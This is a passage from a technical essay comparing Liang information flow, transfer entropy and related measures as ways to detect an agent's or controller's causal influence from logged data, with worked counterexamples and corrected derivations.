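| 0, 0 | 80,000 | −0.000014 ± 0.000022 | 0.000013 ± 0.000022 | −0.0016% | 0.0018% |
| 0.01, 0.01 | 80,000 | 0.00016 ± 0.00007 | 0.00011 ± 0.00006 | 0.018% | 0.015% |
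| 0.01, 0.01 | First 40,000 | 0.00007 ± 0.00008 | 0.00012 ± 0.00007 | – | – |

With a one-way coupling of 0.5, the estimator found the influence and its direction. The weak coupling caused the difficulty. In the full record both flows were significant, but in the first half only the flow from S to A was, which might suggest a one-way influence. Liang calls that conclusion absurd and argues that an analyst needs to know how large a flow is compared with everything else that changes the entropy of S. (The two flows in the shorter record are well within each other's margins, so there was no good reason to call the influence one-way in the first place.)

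Liang therefore divides the flow by the combined size of all three contributions:

$$\tau_{A\to S}=\frac{T_{A\to S}}{|T_{A\to S}|+|\text{own dynamics}|+|\text{noise}|}$$

The total rate of entropy change would not work as a divisor because its parts can cancel, which could push the share above 100%, and because the total is zero in a steady system. In the first run, S loses half of its deviation from the mean at each step, so its own dynamics contribute about −0.5. Noise contributes about 0.22 and the flow about 0.15. Dividing the flow by the sum of the three absolute values gives the 17% in the table.

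Liang interprets a share of 100% as meaning that A accounts for the whole change in the entropy of S. In a steady system, the highest possible share is 50% in the exact continuous-time theory. The entropy of S is constant, so the three contributions to its change sum to zero, and none can exceed half the sum of their absolute values. A share of 17% is therefore about a third of the maximum.

The two directions have different divisors, so similar flows can give different shares. In another of Liang's simulations, the flows were 0.13 and 0.12 nats per step, but the shares were 6.7% and 13%. Liang recommends reporting both the flow and the share, but using only the flow to compare directions. The share also can't be compared with normalised transfer entropy, which has a different divisor. The share is undefined when the flow and divisor are both zero. *A note on causation versus correlation*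 (Liang, 2020) examines this case using sine waves.

Liang also applied the measure to 7,259 daily returns of nine US stocks. Many flows were significant, but few reached a share of 1%. In a longer record of IBM and General Electric, the share from IBM to General Electric peaked at 5.7% in 1971–1975, just after General Electric had sold its computer division and come to rely on IBM's machines. Liang considers this a validation of the method, but it is fairly weak evidence because Liang narrowed the window until the share peaked.

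### An agent that acts at random

The linear formula multiplies the strength of the agent's effect on the system by the same-time covariance of A and S. If that covariance is zero, the flow is zero too, however strong the effect. Liang presents this as a result, that in linear systems "causation implies correlation". For some agents, this property makes the measure miss a strong effect.

The following example is a new calculation and does not come from Liang's papers. An agent picks its action at random at each step, without looking at the system:

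$$S_{t+1}=0.5\,S_t+A_t+\varepsilon_t$$

A and ε are independent standard normal variables. The variance of S settles at 2.67, so each action has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2.67}\approx0.61$ with the next reading. Knowing the action halves the variance of the forecast error, from 2 to 1, which gives a transfer entropy of $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$ nats. Of the actions, only the earlier ones affect the current reading, and the current action is independent of those. The same-time correlation is therefore 0, and so is the Liang flow.

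The flow is still 0 however the analyst shifts the action series, although forcing the action up by one unit would raise the next reading by one unit every time. If the analyst pairs each reading with the action one step earlier, the covariance is 1, but the regression coefficient drops to zero because the current reading already contains everything the earlier action contributes to the next reading. Older actions give the same result. If the analyst pairs each reading with a later action, the covariance is zero again.

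The Liang flow depends on how strongly each action correlates with the previous one. If that correlation is $\varphi$, and the mean and variance of the actions stay the same, the flow is exactly $0.375\,\varphi$ nats per step. The transfer entropies below use one past reading and one past action.

| Correlation between successive actions | Same-time correlation of A and S | Liang flow (nats per step) | Transfer entropy (nats) |
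|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

One unit of action has the same effect on the next reading in every row, but the flow varies in size and even in sign. An agent that repeats its actions pushes S further in the direction it has already moved, which spreads S out, while an agent that alternates partly undoes its last push. Transfer entropy, by contrast, shrinks as the same-time correlation gets stronger, as the formula from Cattafesta and colleagues predicts.

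The flow in Liang's own simulation also depends on memory. Series A keeps 0.6 of its previous value at each step. If it kept none, the flow would be 0 instead of 0.15, even though the coupling would still be 0.5.

In a real log the sample covariance is never exactly zero. With 10,000 steps of random actions, the estimated flow would typically be around 0.006 nats per step, and its sign would be due to chance. The standard error contains the same small covariance, so the 90% margin would be only about 0.0001 and the flow would count as highly significant. The significance test would therefore detect the link, as a Granger test would, but an operator who looked at the size of the flow would dismiss it as negligible.

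### Whether zero flow means no influence

The random agent doesn't contradict the principle of nil causality, which guarantees only that the flow is zero where there is no influence. But Liang also uses the converse, that there is no influence where the flow is zero. The 2021 paper defines A as a cause of S if and only if the flow from A to S is not zero, and Liang and colleagues repeat in 2024 that a variable with zero flow is not causal. This definition makes "causation implies correlation" true in linear systems. But if causation means that setting the action differently would change the system, the random agent is a counterexample.

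The linear estimator is only an approximation, and Liang and colleagues warn that it cannot replace the general formula. The general formula can give a nonzero flow when A and S are uncorrelated but dependent in some nonlinear way. But it also gives zero if A and S are fully independent at the same instant, however nonlinear the system is. This is because, for each fixed value of A, the formula integrates a derivative over the whole range of S, and the result is zero.

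In two of Liang's own examples in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, the flow from one variable to another is zero or close to it, even though the first appears in the second's equation. In one example, $dx/dt=-y$ and $dy/dt=x$, so each variable's rate of change depends only on the other. If the variables start with equal variances and no correlation, both flows stay at zero. The other example is the Rössler system, a standard chaotic model with three variables. The equation for its third variable, $z$, contains the first, $x$, but the flow from $x$ to $z$ was close to zero in a simulation that used the general formula and about 33 million starting points. Liang calls this result surprising, suggests that rules in an equation may have no causal power by themselves, and leaves the question for further study. A simpler explanation is that one variable can influence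 another even when the flow between them is zero.

If an action stays in force for a while, S begins to respond while the action is still in place, so the action and S become correlated. Because the theory treats time as continuous, a defender could object that the random agent is artificial. That objection is a good one for a monitor that takes many readings during each action, but it doesn't help an operator whose log has one fresh decision and one reading per step.

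Liang has a separate formula for systems that move in steps. It compares the entropy of the next reading with its entropy when the action is frozen during the step. For the random agent, the variance of the next reading is 2.67 normally and 1.67 with the action frozen, so the flow is $\tfrac12\ln(2.67/1.67)\approx0.235$ nats. This version detects the influence even though the system is linear and the same-time correlation is zero, so the zero flow comes from the continuous-time formula and the estimator derived from it. In general, however, the stepwise formula requires the full probability distributions, and estimating those from a log raises the same difficulties as estimating transfer entropy.

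### Van Leeuwen's objections

Van Leeuwen (2026), in *Information Flow in geophysical systems*, credits Liang and Kleeman with a major advance, but objects that they used a heuristic argument to separate S's own contribution from the transferred part. Van Leeuwen therefore considers the split partly arbitrary. *Quantum Liang Information Flow as Causation Quantifier* (2022), which extends the measure to quantum systems, also describes the original step as heuristic.

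Liang acknowledges the 2005 argument was heuristic but says the later work proves it. If S's own contribution is defined as the change in S's entropy while A is frozen for an instant, then the proof shows that this contribution equals the average of $\partial F_S/\partial S$ when there is no noise. The proof doesn't show that freezing A for an instant is the right way to separate S's contribution from A's. The choice affects the result for the random agent, where freezing the action for an instant gives 0 and freezing it for a whole step gives 0.235 nats.

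Van Leeuwen also objects that the results depend on the choice of variables, because a nonlinear transformation changes Shannon entropy. Van Leeuwen's example is the water content of a cloud, which would give different flows from its logarithm. An operator faces the same choice between response time and its logarithm. The objection seems too broad, because in a system without noise, switching to the logarithm leaves the flow in the exact two-variable formula unchanged. That flow is the difference between the rate at which the entropy of S changes and the contribution of S's own dynamics, and the switch changes both by the same amount. The normalised share does change, because its divisor includes that contribution. The linear estimate also changes, because a relation that is linear in milliseconds is curved in their logarithm.

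Liang's information flow depends on how fast entropy changes, not on its level. It therefore matters little that the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as uncertainty. For example, measuring response time in seconds instead of milliseconds lowers the entropy by a constant and leaves the flow unchanged.

Van Leeuwen's remaining objections are that the general formula needs integrals over every variable, which is not feasible for large physical models with millions of them, and that freezing one variable, such as air pressure, can make a simulation unphysical. Van Leeuwen instead proposes measuring information as the difference between a variable's current and long-term distributions, which requires no freezing, and tested this on two simulated fluid models with 200 parallel runs of each. The method requires the system's equations and many runs,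 so an operator with one log and no model could not use it directly.

### More than two series

The two-variable estimator can give a nonzero flow from A to S when a shared cause drives both. The version in Liang's 2021 paper adds the other recorded series to the regression and multiplies A's coefficient by the same ratio as before, $C_{SA}/C_{SS}$. The normaliser sums the sizes of all the flows into S and of the contributions from S's own dynamics and noise.

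Liang tested this on six simulated series with seven links between them. One series, $X_6$, drove both $X_2$ and $X_5$. From 10,000 steps, the method recovered all seven links and added no false ones, not even between $X_2$ and $X_5$. However, $X_6$ was among the recorded series, so this test does not show whether the method would avoid a false link between $X_2$ and $X_5$ if $X_6$ were unrecorded.

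The flows in this test were a poor guide to the strength of the links. $X_1$ influenced $X_2$ with a coefficient of −0.5 and a flow of 0.01 nats per step, while $X_6$ influenced it with a coefficient of 0.8 and a flow of 0.19. The second coefficient was only 1.6 times as large in magnitude, but the flow was about 19 times as large because the same-time covariance was much smaller for $X_1$. Without memory in $X_6$, both of its flows would have been zero.

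Liang then made the noise 100 times stronger, found almost the same flows, and concluded that the method is very robust to noise. But in a linear system, multiplying all the noise by 100 makes every fluctuation 100 times larger, and the estimator doesn't depend on scale. Errors in the monitor's readings would be a different and harder test. The method also found the same seven links from a record of only 500 steps, which is a more useful result for an operator.

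In a second test, with three coupled chaotic oscillators, some flows that should have been zero came out nonzero. Liang attributes this to the linear assumption and writes that the method will not reach its full power until someone removes that assumption.

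## Periodic and deterministic signals

An agent that acts on a fixed schedule can control a system completely while same-time correlation and transfer entropy are both zero. Suppose an agent repeatedly cycles the size limit of a cache, a store of recently used data, through above normal, normal, below normal and normal. Memory use follows the limit one step later, and the agent never checks memory use.

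| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache limit (A) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Memory in use (S) | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two series have the same four-step cycle, and S lags by one step. At every step one of the two values is 0, so the same-time correlation over whole cycles is 0. The correlation is 1 if we pair each action with the next reading, and −1 if we pair each reading with the next action. Lagged correlation therefore detects the link but doesn't show which series drives the other.

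The transfer entropy from the action to memory use depends on how many past readings of memory use the analyst includes. With one past reading, it is 0.5 bits. If memory use is normal now, it will be high or low at the next step, equally often, and only the action shows which. If it is high or low now, it will be normal next. With two past readings, the transfer entropy is 0, because each reading is the negative of the one two steps earlier. The transfer entropy from memory use to the action has the same two values, although memory use has no effect on the agent.

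The 0.5 bits would be poor evidence of influence anyway, because any unrelated series with the same cycle and quarter-cycle delay, such as visitor numbers, would produce it. A surrogate test does not solve the problem. Shuffling the actions destroys their cycle and brings the transfer entropy close to 0, so 0.5 bits looks highly significant even for the unrelated visitor numbers. *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) uses a more careful test for coupled oscillators. It shifts the whole source series by a random time, which keeps the cycle but breaks its alignment with the target. That makes sense for oscillators that drift, but with an exact four-step cycle, half of all shifts give 0.5 bits again, so the agent's influence would never test as significant.

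Mutual information can be zero because two quantities are independent, or because one of them had no uncertainty to begin with. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, illustrate this with a signal that switches at random between two values. Its starting value gives no information about its later value if the signal switches very fast, or if the starting value is already known. The cache is an example of the second case, because two past readings leave no uncertainty for the action to remove. *Sound Masking Strategies for Interference with Mosquito Hearing* (2025) nevertheless interprets a transfer entropy of zero as complete independence between a target sound and the response to it, an inference that is unsafe for a regular signal.

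### Liang and Yang's oscillator

A quarter-cycle delay is an obvious challenge to Liang's principle that causation implies correlation in linear systems. Liang and Yang (2021), in *A Note on Causation versus Correlation in an Extreme Situation*, take it up directly. They consider an event that follows a cosine wave and causes another event a quarter-cycle later. With the names used here, their model is

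$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-S,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=A$$

with the solution $A=\cos t$ and $S=\sin t$. Over whole cycles the covariance is zero, so the Liang flow is zero in both directions.

In this model, A responds to S as strongly as S responds to A, whereas an agent on a schedule would follow a clock and ignore the system. Such an agent could produce exactly the same two records, so the model's feedback loop is an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the records.

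Liang and Yang attribute the zero to the lack of randomness. A noiseless cycle produces no new information, so the divisor used to normalise the flow is also zero, and the normalised flow becomes 0/0. They also say that Granger's test explicitly excludes such deterministic series. To give 0/0 a value, they add noise to both equations, calculate the normalised flow and let the noise shrink to zero. They report that the normalised flow from A to S approaches 100%, and conclude that the oscillator doesn't contradict the principle.

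They also concede that the reverse share is 100%, so the measure does not identify a direction. Leading by a quarter of a cycle is the same as lagging by three quarters. The derivation in Liang and Yang's 2020 preprint covers only the flow from the lagging series to the leading one, the opposite of the influence in question. The 2021 article adds the other direction.

### Correcting the derivation

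The 100% depends on an error in the algebra. Let $c$ be the covariance of A and S, and let $g_A$ and $g_S$ be the noise strengths, meaning the variance that noise adds to each variable per unit of time. If the two noises are independent, Liang and Yang's own equations for the variances and covariance are

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{var}(A)}{dt}=-2c+g_A,\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{var}(S)}{dt}=2c+g_S,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=\mathrm{var}(A)-\mathrm{var}(S)$$

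Differentiating the last equation and substituting the other two gives

$$\frac{d^2c}{dt^2}=-4c+(g_A-g_S)$$

Liang and Yang's solution contains the term $\tfrac12(g_A-g_S)\,t^2$, which would be right if the equation had no $-4c$ term. The correct term is the constant $(g_A-g_S)/4$, as substitution confirms. They also keep a term for noise common to both variables, which should have vanished when they differentiated because it is constant. The error in the first term makes the covariance grow with the square of time until it far exceeds the noise. One of the limits in the article is $1/(1-1/t^2)$, which is 133% at $t=2$, although a share cannot exceed 100% by definition.

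The corrected results below are a new calculation and do not come from Liang and Yang. If $c_0$ is the initial covariance and $v_0$ is the initial variance of A minus that of S, then

$$c(t)=c_0\cos 2t+\frac{v_0}{2}\sin 2t+\frac{g_A-g_S}{4}\,(1-\cos 2t)$$

The covariance oscillates and never grows beyond a fixed size. The normalised flows are

$$\tau_{A\to S}=\frac{c}{|c|+g_S/2},\qquad \tau_{S\to A}=\frac{-c}{|c|+g_A/2}$$

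The result as the noise disappears depends on the initial spread of the two variables and on how the noise is removed. Where the table gives a range, the share varies within that range over the cycle.

| Initial spread | How the noise disappears | Share A→S | Share S→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal or correlated | Both noises shrink to zero | +100% or −100%, alternating | −100% or +100%, alternating |
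| Equal and uncorrelated | Equal noises shrink together | 0% | 0% |
| Equal and uncorrelated | A's noise stays three times S's as both shrink | 0% to 67% | 0% to −40% |
| Equal and uncorrelated | S's noise shrinks, A's stays | 100% | 0% to −50% |
| Equal and uncorrelated | A's noise shrinks, S's stays | 0% to −50% | 100% |

Plotting many possible pairs of A and S as points helps explain the table. The points form a cloud, which the equations rotate. A round cloud stays round as it turns, so A and S remain uncorrelated. Equal noise makes a round cloud larger without changing its shape. An elongated cloud tilts first one way and then the other, so the covariance switches sign every quarter-cycle.

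The last two rows correspond to Liang and Yang's limits, which remove the noise from the receiving variable and keep it in the other, so the system never becomes noiseless. The two figures of 100% come from different limits. If the noise stays in A, only the flow from A to S has a share of 100%, and if it stays in S, only the reverse flow does. If an analyst used one of these limits to find the direction, the answer would depend only on which variable they had left noisy.

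An operator would not add noise to the log, but the linear estimator has the same instability without it. With closely spaced readings over exactly one cycle, the estimate is 0/0. Over one and a quarter cycles, starting at the peak of A, the covariance is slightly positive, and the estimated flow from A to S is 0.10 nats per unit of time. Noise and internal dynamics add nothing to the divisor, so the estimated share is +100% from A to S and −100% from S to A. Starting the log a quarter-cycle later reverses both signs.

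### A damped oscillator

Friction and continuing noise make the oscillator more realistic and remove the 0/0. The following example is also a new calculation. Both variables lose a tenth of their deviation per unit of time, and independent noise of equal strength $g$ keeps them moving:

$$dA=(-0.1A-S)\,dt+\sqrt{g}\,dW_A,\qquad dS=(A-0.1S)\,dt+\sqrt{g}\,dW_S$$

The angular frequency is 1, so one cycle takes about 6.3 units of time. In the steady state, A and S have equal variances and zero covariance, so the Liang flow is exactly zero in both directions. The share is 0%, and it is well defined here because the system's own dynamics and the noise each contribute 0.1 nats per unit of time to the divisor. Weaker noise leaves all these figures unchanged.

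Yet raising A by one unit raises S by an average of 0.85 units a quarter-cycle later. Liang's measure misses this effect even though the damped oscillator is linear, Gaussian and continuous in time, as the linear formula requires. This failure is harder to dismiss than the one with the agent that acts at random, where one could object that the system moves in discrete steps.

Transfer entropy detects this influence. With one reading every quarter-cycle, the current value of S does not help predict the next one, but knowing the current action reduces the variance of the next reading to 27% of what it would otherwise be. With one past reading and one past action, the transfer entropy is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.27\approx0.655$ nats. The transfer entropy is the same in the other direction, as it should be, because the influence is mutual.

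The result depends on when the monitor takes its readings:

| Time between readings | Correlation of A with the next S | Transfer entropy, one-step history (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of a cycle | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| One quarter of a cycle | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| One half of a cycle | 0 | 0 |

Over half a cycle, the push that an action gives S in the first quarter cancels out in the second. If an operator recorded the oscillator at that interval, lagged correlation and transfer entropy would not detect the action's effect. More frequent readings would let these two measures detect it, but not the Liang flow, which depends on the same-time covariance.

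The zero flow requires equal noise in A and S. If A's noise is three times as strong as S's, the flow from A to S is 0.05 nats per unit of time, a share of 25%, and the reverse flow is −0.05, a share of −17%. The links between the variables are unchanged, so the flow reflects which variable has more noise.

### Two series that copy each other

A simpler example shows why no amount of data settles the question for a deterministic system. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two series of zeros and ones. At each step, each series copies the other's previous value. If they start with opposite values, both alternate forever:

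| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each series gets its values entirely by copying the other, but it is also perfectly predictable from its own past, so the transfer entropy is 0 bits in both directions. Ay and Polani then replace the copying rule with one in which each series reverses its own previous value and ignores the other. This produces the same records, so the transfer entropy is again 0 bits.

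A could be the mode that an agent requests and S the mode that the system reports. The agent might always request the mode it last saw, while the system switches to whichever mode the agent last requested. Or the agent and the system might each run on a timer. Holding the request at 1 would distinguish the two cases, because only a system that copies the agent would stop alternating. Ay and Polani's own measure, which they calculate from such interventions, is 1 bit for the copying pair and 0 for the pair on timers.

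Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues use the copying example in *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013) to argue that transfer entropy is an unsatisfactory measure of causal strength, and they propose a measure based on cutting causal links. They admit that the example is somewhat unfair, since no observation could distinguish copying from its alternative. Schamberg and Coleman describe the general problem in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018). A series can be easy to predict from its own past even if that past is not its cause. Directed information, a close relative of transfer entropy, can then be zero even when another series is in some sense the only cause.

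To answer the charge of unfairness, Janzing and colleagues let each series make a copying error with probability $\varepsilon$. The errors distinguish the two explanations, because a copied error moves from one series to the other. The transfer entropy is

$$TE_{A\to S}=H_2\big(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big)-H_2(\varepsilon)$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The values below follow from this formula.

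| Copying errors | Mutual information of A and the next S (bits) | Transfer entropy (bits) | Normalised transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.009 | 45% |

As copying becomes more reliable, each action determines the next reading more completely, but below an error rate of about 10% the transfer entropy falls towards zero. Janzing and colleagues regard this as plainly wrong for a measure of causal strength. But it makes sense if transfer entropy measures how much the agent's log improves forecasts, because a system that rarely departs from its pattern is easy to forecast without the log. An operator who compared two agents by transfer entropy could easily rank an error-prone one above a reliable one.

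Normalising rescues the measure only in part. The share rises towards 50% as the errors disappear, and is 0/0 when there are none. That resembles Liang and Yang's problem, and it has the same weakness. If the agent's error rate $\varepsilon_A$ differs from the system's error rate $\varepsilon_S$, a further calculation shows that the share tends to

$$\frac{\varepsilon_A}{\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_S}$$

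as both become small. It can therefore approach any value from 0% to 100%, depending on which series makes more errors. The reason is that the agent's log improves the forecast only through the agent's own errors. Everything else in the log is already in the system's past.

Janzing and colleagues also analyse a version with continuous values, in which each variable is a slightly reduced copy of the other plus noise. This is the damped oscillator read every quarter-cycle, except that one sign differs. If the analyst uses the system's whole past, the transfer entropy tends to $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$ nats as the noise becomes small. For a damping of 0.1 it is 0.27 nats, less than half the 0.655 nats from a single past reading. With no noise or damping, it is zero. Even a trace of noise therefore changes the result from no influence to clear influence, provided that the monitor can measure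 the noise.

### Zero or infinite transfer entropy

Noiseless systems with continuous values pose a further difficulty, which Bian and Bollt (2025) state as a theorem in *The problem of infinite information flow*. Suppose the current action and reading together determine the next reading exactly. The transfer entropy is zero if the current reading alone also determines the next one, and infinite if the current reading leaves a continuous range of possible next values. It is infinite in the second case because knowing the action fixes a real number to infinitely many decimal places, each of which adds information.

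An undamped oscillator can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose its phase and amplitude vary from run to run, and the monitor reads it every quarter-cycle. If the monitor uses only one past reading, the next value could lie anywhere in a range, so the transfer entropy is infinite. If it uses two, the transfer entropy is zero, because each reading is the negative of the one two steps earlier. If every run has the same known amplitude, one past reading leaves only two possible next values, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

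The last case falls under an exception in the theorem, which allows the transfer entropy to be finite when the known past leaves only discrete values possible for the next reading. In a noiseless system, an agent that can only add capacity, remove it or do nothing leaves at most three possible next readings, so one action can supply at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The infinite result concerns agents with continuous actions, such as setting a processor allowance or the angle of a robot's joint.

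A computer always returns a finite number, because the record is finite and the method has limited resolution. Bian and Bollt note that much of the literature tests only whether the value differs from zero and treats its size as an artefact of limited data. Their concern is that the theoretical values cannot rank influences. They compare two rules for the next value of V, given an input U:

$$V_{t+1}=U_t+V_t \bmod 1,\qquad V_{t+1}=100\,(U_t+V_t)\bmod 1$$

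Here "mod 1" means keeping only the digits after the decimal point. Someone who knows U and V to two decimal places can predict the next value to within about 0.02 if the rule is the plain sum, but learns nothing about it if the rule multiplies the sum by 100. The transfer entropy is infinite for both rules, although one would expect the plain sum to transmit more information.

Adding noise makes the values finite but does not restore the ranking. Bian and Bollt prove this for maps on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniformly distributed inputs and uniform noise of width $\epsilon$. A map that shifts its input and one that stretches it many times both give $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ nats, which is 4.6 nats for noise of width 0.01. As with Liang and Yang's limit, the value depends on the noise that the analyst chose to add.

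Bian and Bollt propose sorting the values into bins of equal width instead. For a map that stretches its input $d$ times and wraps it around, with evenly distributed inputs and $L$ bins, the mutual information between input and output is

$$I=\ln L-\ln d$$

as long as $L$ is larger than $d$. With 300 bins, stretching by 2 gives 5.0 nats and stretching by 100 gives 1.1. Doubling the number of bins adds 0.69 nats to both and leaves the difference of 3.9 nats unchanged. The size of each value is thus partly a product of the bins, but a comparison with the same bins can still rank the maps. For transfer entropy, they would calculate such a value for each possible past of the system and take the average.

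For more general maps, they conjecture that as the bin width $\Delta$ shrinks, the mutual information approaches $-\ln\Delta$ plus a quantity that depends only on the map and its input. They call the negative of that quantity the "relative ambiguity". They leave the proof for later work and say that the formula fails where a map compresses its input. In simulations with sine-shaped maps, which compress their input in places, the formula still reproduced the trend.

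As stated, the conjecture also fails for a simple shift. Suppose the output is the input plus 1/3, and the analyst keeps halving the bins, starting from a width of 1. The shift maps each input bin onto a third of one output bin and two thirds of its neighbour. The mutual information stays about 0.64 nats below the conjectured value, however narrow the bins. For shifts, the shortfall is never more than 0.69 nats, so it cannot explain large differences between maps, but small differences could come from the position of the bins.

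Noiseless simulations are still used to test these measures. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), which describes a software library, plots the transfer entropy between two of 24 coupled oscillators as the coupling grows, using one noiseless run for each point. The theorem does not apply directly here, because the other 22 oscillators also affect the next value, but the heights of the curve are still not guaranteed to be amounts of information. The library's test on two Rössler systems with a one-way link uses noiseless data more cautiously. It relies only on the difference between the forward and backward estimates, where a positive value means the correct direction.

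An operator can test whether a transfer entropy value mainly reflects the bin width by halving that width several times. With noisy coupling and enough data, the value should level off. If it keeps rising by a similar amount each time, the link may be close to deterministic, in which case the value mainly reflects the bin width. The test needs a long enough log, because narrower bins also increase the upward bias.

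## Agents that react to the system they act on

The scheduled agent in the previous section did not observe the system, but most useful agents do. A thermostat, for example, runs the furnace more on a cold night and less on a mild one, which keeps the room at 20 °C. The furnace's output correlates almost perfectly with the outdoor temperature and hardly at all with the indoor temperature, even though it affects only the indoor temperature. Someone with only the furnace log and the indoor readings could conclude that the furnace does nothing. An autoscaler that holds response time at a target can produce the same pattern in its logs.

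### Kennaway's simulated controller

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind. If A is its action, S the quantity it controls, R the target and D the sum of all outside disturbances, the equations are

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,(R-S),\qquad S=A+D$$

The controller changes its action in proportion to the current error, so its action at any moment is the sum of past errors times the gain, $k$. Engineers call this an integrating controller. The Kubernetes rule works in nearly the same way. It repeatedly multiplies the number of copies by the ratio of load to target, so the logarithm of the number of copies accumulates past errors, apart from rounding and limits.

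Kennaway set the gain to 100, which lets the controller settle in about 0.01 seconds, and held the target at 0. The disturbance varied smoothly and at random on a scale of about a second. The run lasted 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds.

| Pair | Causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled quantity | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Direct | 0.043 |
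| Action and disturbance | Only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because two unrelated series as smooth as D often correlate that much by chance in a run of this length. That seems too cautious for the correlation of 0.043 between D and S. The controller shrank the disturbance by a factor of 23.2, and if A and S are uncorrelated, the correlation between D and S must be 1/23.2, or 0.043. It reflects a real effect of the disturbance, but a better controller would make it smaller.

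The near-zero correlation between A and S is a mathematical necessity. With the target at 0, the first equation makes S proportional to the rate of change of A, and Kennaway proves that a bounded quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. The proof rests on one integral:

$$\int_0^T A\,\frac{dA}{dt}\,dt=\frac{A(T)^2-A(0)^2}{2}$$

If A has a mean of zero, its covariance with its rate of change is this integral divided by $T$. The integral stays bounded as the log gets longer, so the covariance shrinks towards zero. The correlation therefore shrinks too, and changing the gain doesn't restore it. The correlation stayed at zero even when Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller could respond. Liang's linear flow is proportional to the same covariance, so it is also zero.

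Kennaway also added a delay between action and effect, and reports that the correlations hardly changed, even between shifted series. But at a gain of 100, the controller is stable only if the delay is below about 0.01 seconds, and longer shifts do produce a correlation. A new calculation that approximates the autocorrelation of D by a bell curve gives a correlation of about +0.6 between each action and the reading a quarter of a second later, and about −0.6 between each reading and the action a quarter of a second later. This pattern follows from the controller's rule alone, however strongly the action affects S, so an operator who found it would have detected the agent's policy but would not have shown that its actions affect S.

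Some controllers leave a same-time correlation between the action A and the system state S. A proportional controller sets A to a multiple of the current error, so with a fixed target A and S correlate at exactly −1, which again reflects only the policy. In Kennaway's proportional example, the target varied and the correlation was −0.041.

Recording most of the disturbance can still leave the action's effect on S hard to detect. In another run, Kennaway assumed that the monitor recorded 90% of the variance of the disturbance, D. The action plus all of D equals S exactly, but the action plus the recorded part of D correlated with S at only 0.132, because the unrecorded part was about seven times as large as the fluctuations in S. Similarly, a traffic monitor that misses a tenth of the variance could be of little use for detecting the effect of a good autoscaler.

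Slow sampling can hide a causal link even from measures that don't rely on correlation. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Current and voltage are uncorrelated, but closely spaced readings trace smooth curves that reveal the link. Kennaway then generated a random voltage whose values were unrelated if they were more than one unit of time apart. When the sampling interval is longer than that, the readings form a shapeless cloud, and no measure of dependence, including transfer entropy, can find the link. A monitor that samples more slowly than the system fluctuates will therefore miss such a link whichever statistic it uses.

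### When past readings determine the action

Transfer entropy fails under feedback for a separate reason. Suppose that each action is a fixed function of recorded readings, $A_t=f(S_t,S_{t-1},\dots)$, and that the analyst conditions on all the readings that the function uses. Anyone who has those readings can work out the action, so the action log adds nothing to the forecast:

$$H\big(S_{t+1}\mid S_t^{(m)},A_t\big)=H\big(S_{t+1}\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad TE_{A\to S}=0$$

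The same is true of earlier actions if the readings go back far enough to determine them. The proof doesn't depend on how A affects S, so transfer entropy is zero however strong the effect is. The proof applies to Kennaway's controller, whose action is the accumulated past error, if the history goes back to a known starting point.

In an invented example, S is the response time in milliseconds above target, and A is the number of extra processor cores that the agent assigns:

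$$S_{t+1}=0.9\,S_t-20\,A_t+e_t,\qquad A_t=0.02\,S_t$$

Without the agent, the site would keep 90% of a slowdown from one step to the next. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives $S_{t+1}=0.5\,S_t+e_t$, so the agent reduces this to 50%. The log would be exactly the same if the site kept 50% by itself and the agent had no effect, or if the site kept only 30% by itself and each core added 10 ms. No statistic computed from the two records can distinguish these cases. Transfer entropy is 0, and Liang's linear estimate is 0/0 because A is an exact multiple of S. Regressing the next reading on the action alone is worse, because the coefficient implies that each core slows the site by 25 ms.

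Economists argued over this problem in the 1980s. Buiter's *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* showed that money can stabilise output without Granger-causing it. Clive Granger called Buiter's framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic", because governments control their instruments imperfectly, know things the public does not, and work from imperfect models. Buiter added these complications to the equations in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986). He found that past policy still didn't help predict the economy, although changing the policy rule would change how the economy behaved.

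Buiter's result still holds when policy contains random errors, but only because policy in the model takes effect within the same period. By the next period, the economy's past values already reflect the error, so knowing the error does not improve the forecast. Buiter says that the results hold for any delay, but if policy takes one period to have an effect, last period's random error does improve the forecast. An operator with careless time stamps can therefore miss a real effect by pairing each action with a reading that already reflects it.

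For effects that arrive within one step, Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, describe directed information, which adds a same-time term to transfer entropy:

$$I(A_t;S_t\mid \text{past of }A,\ \text{past of }S)$$

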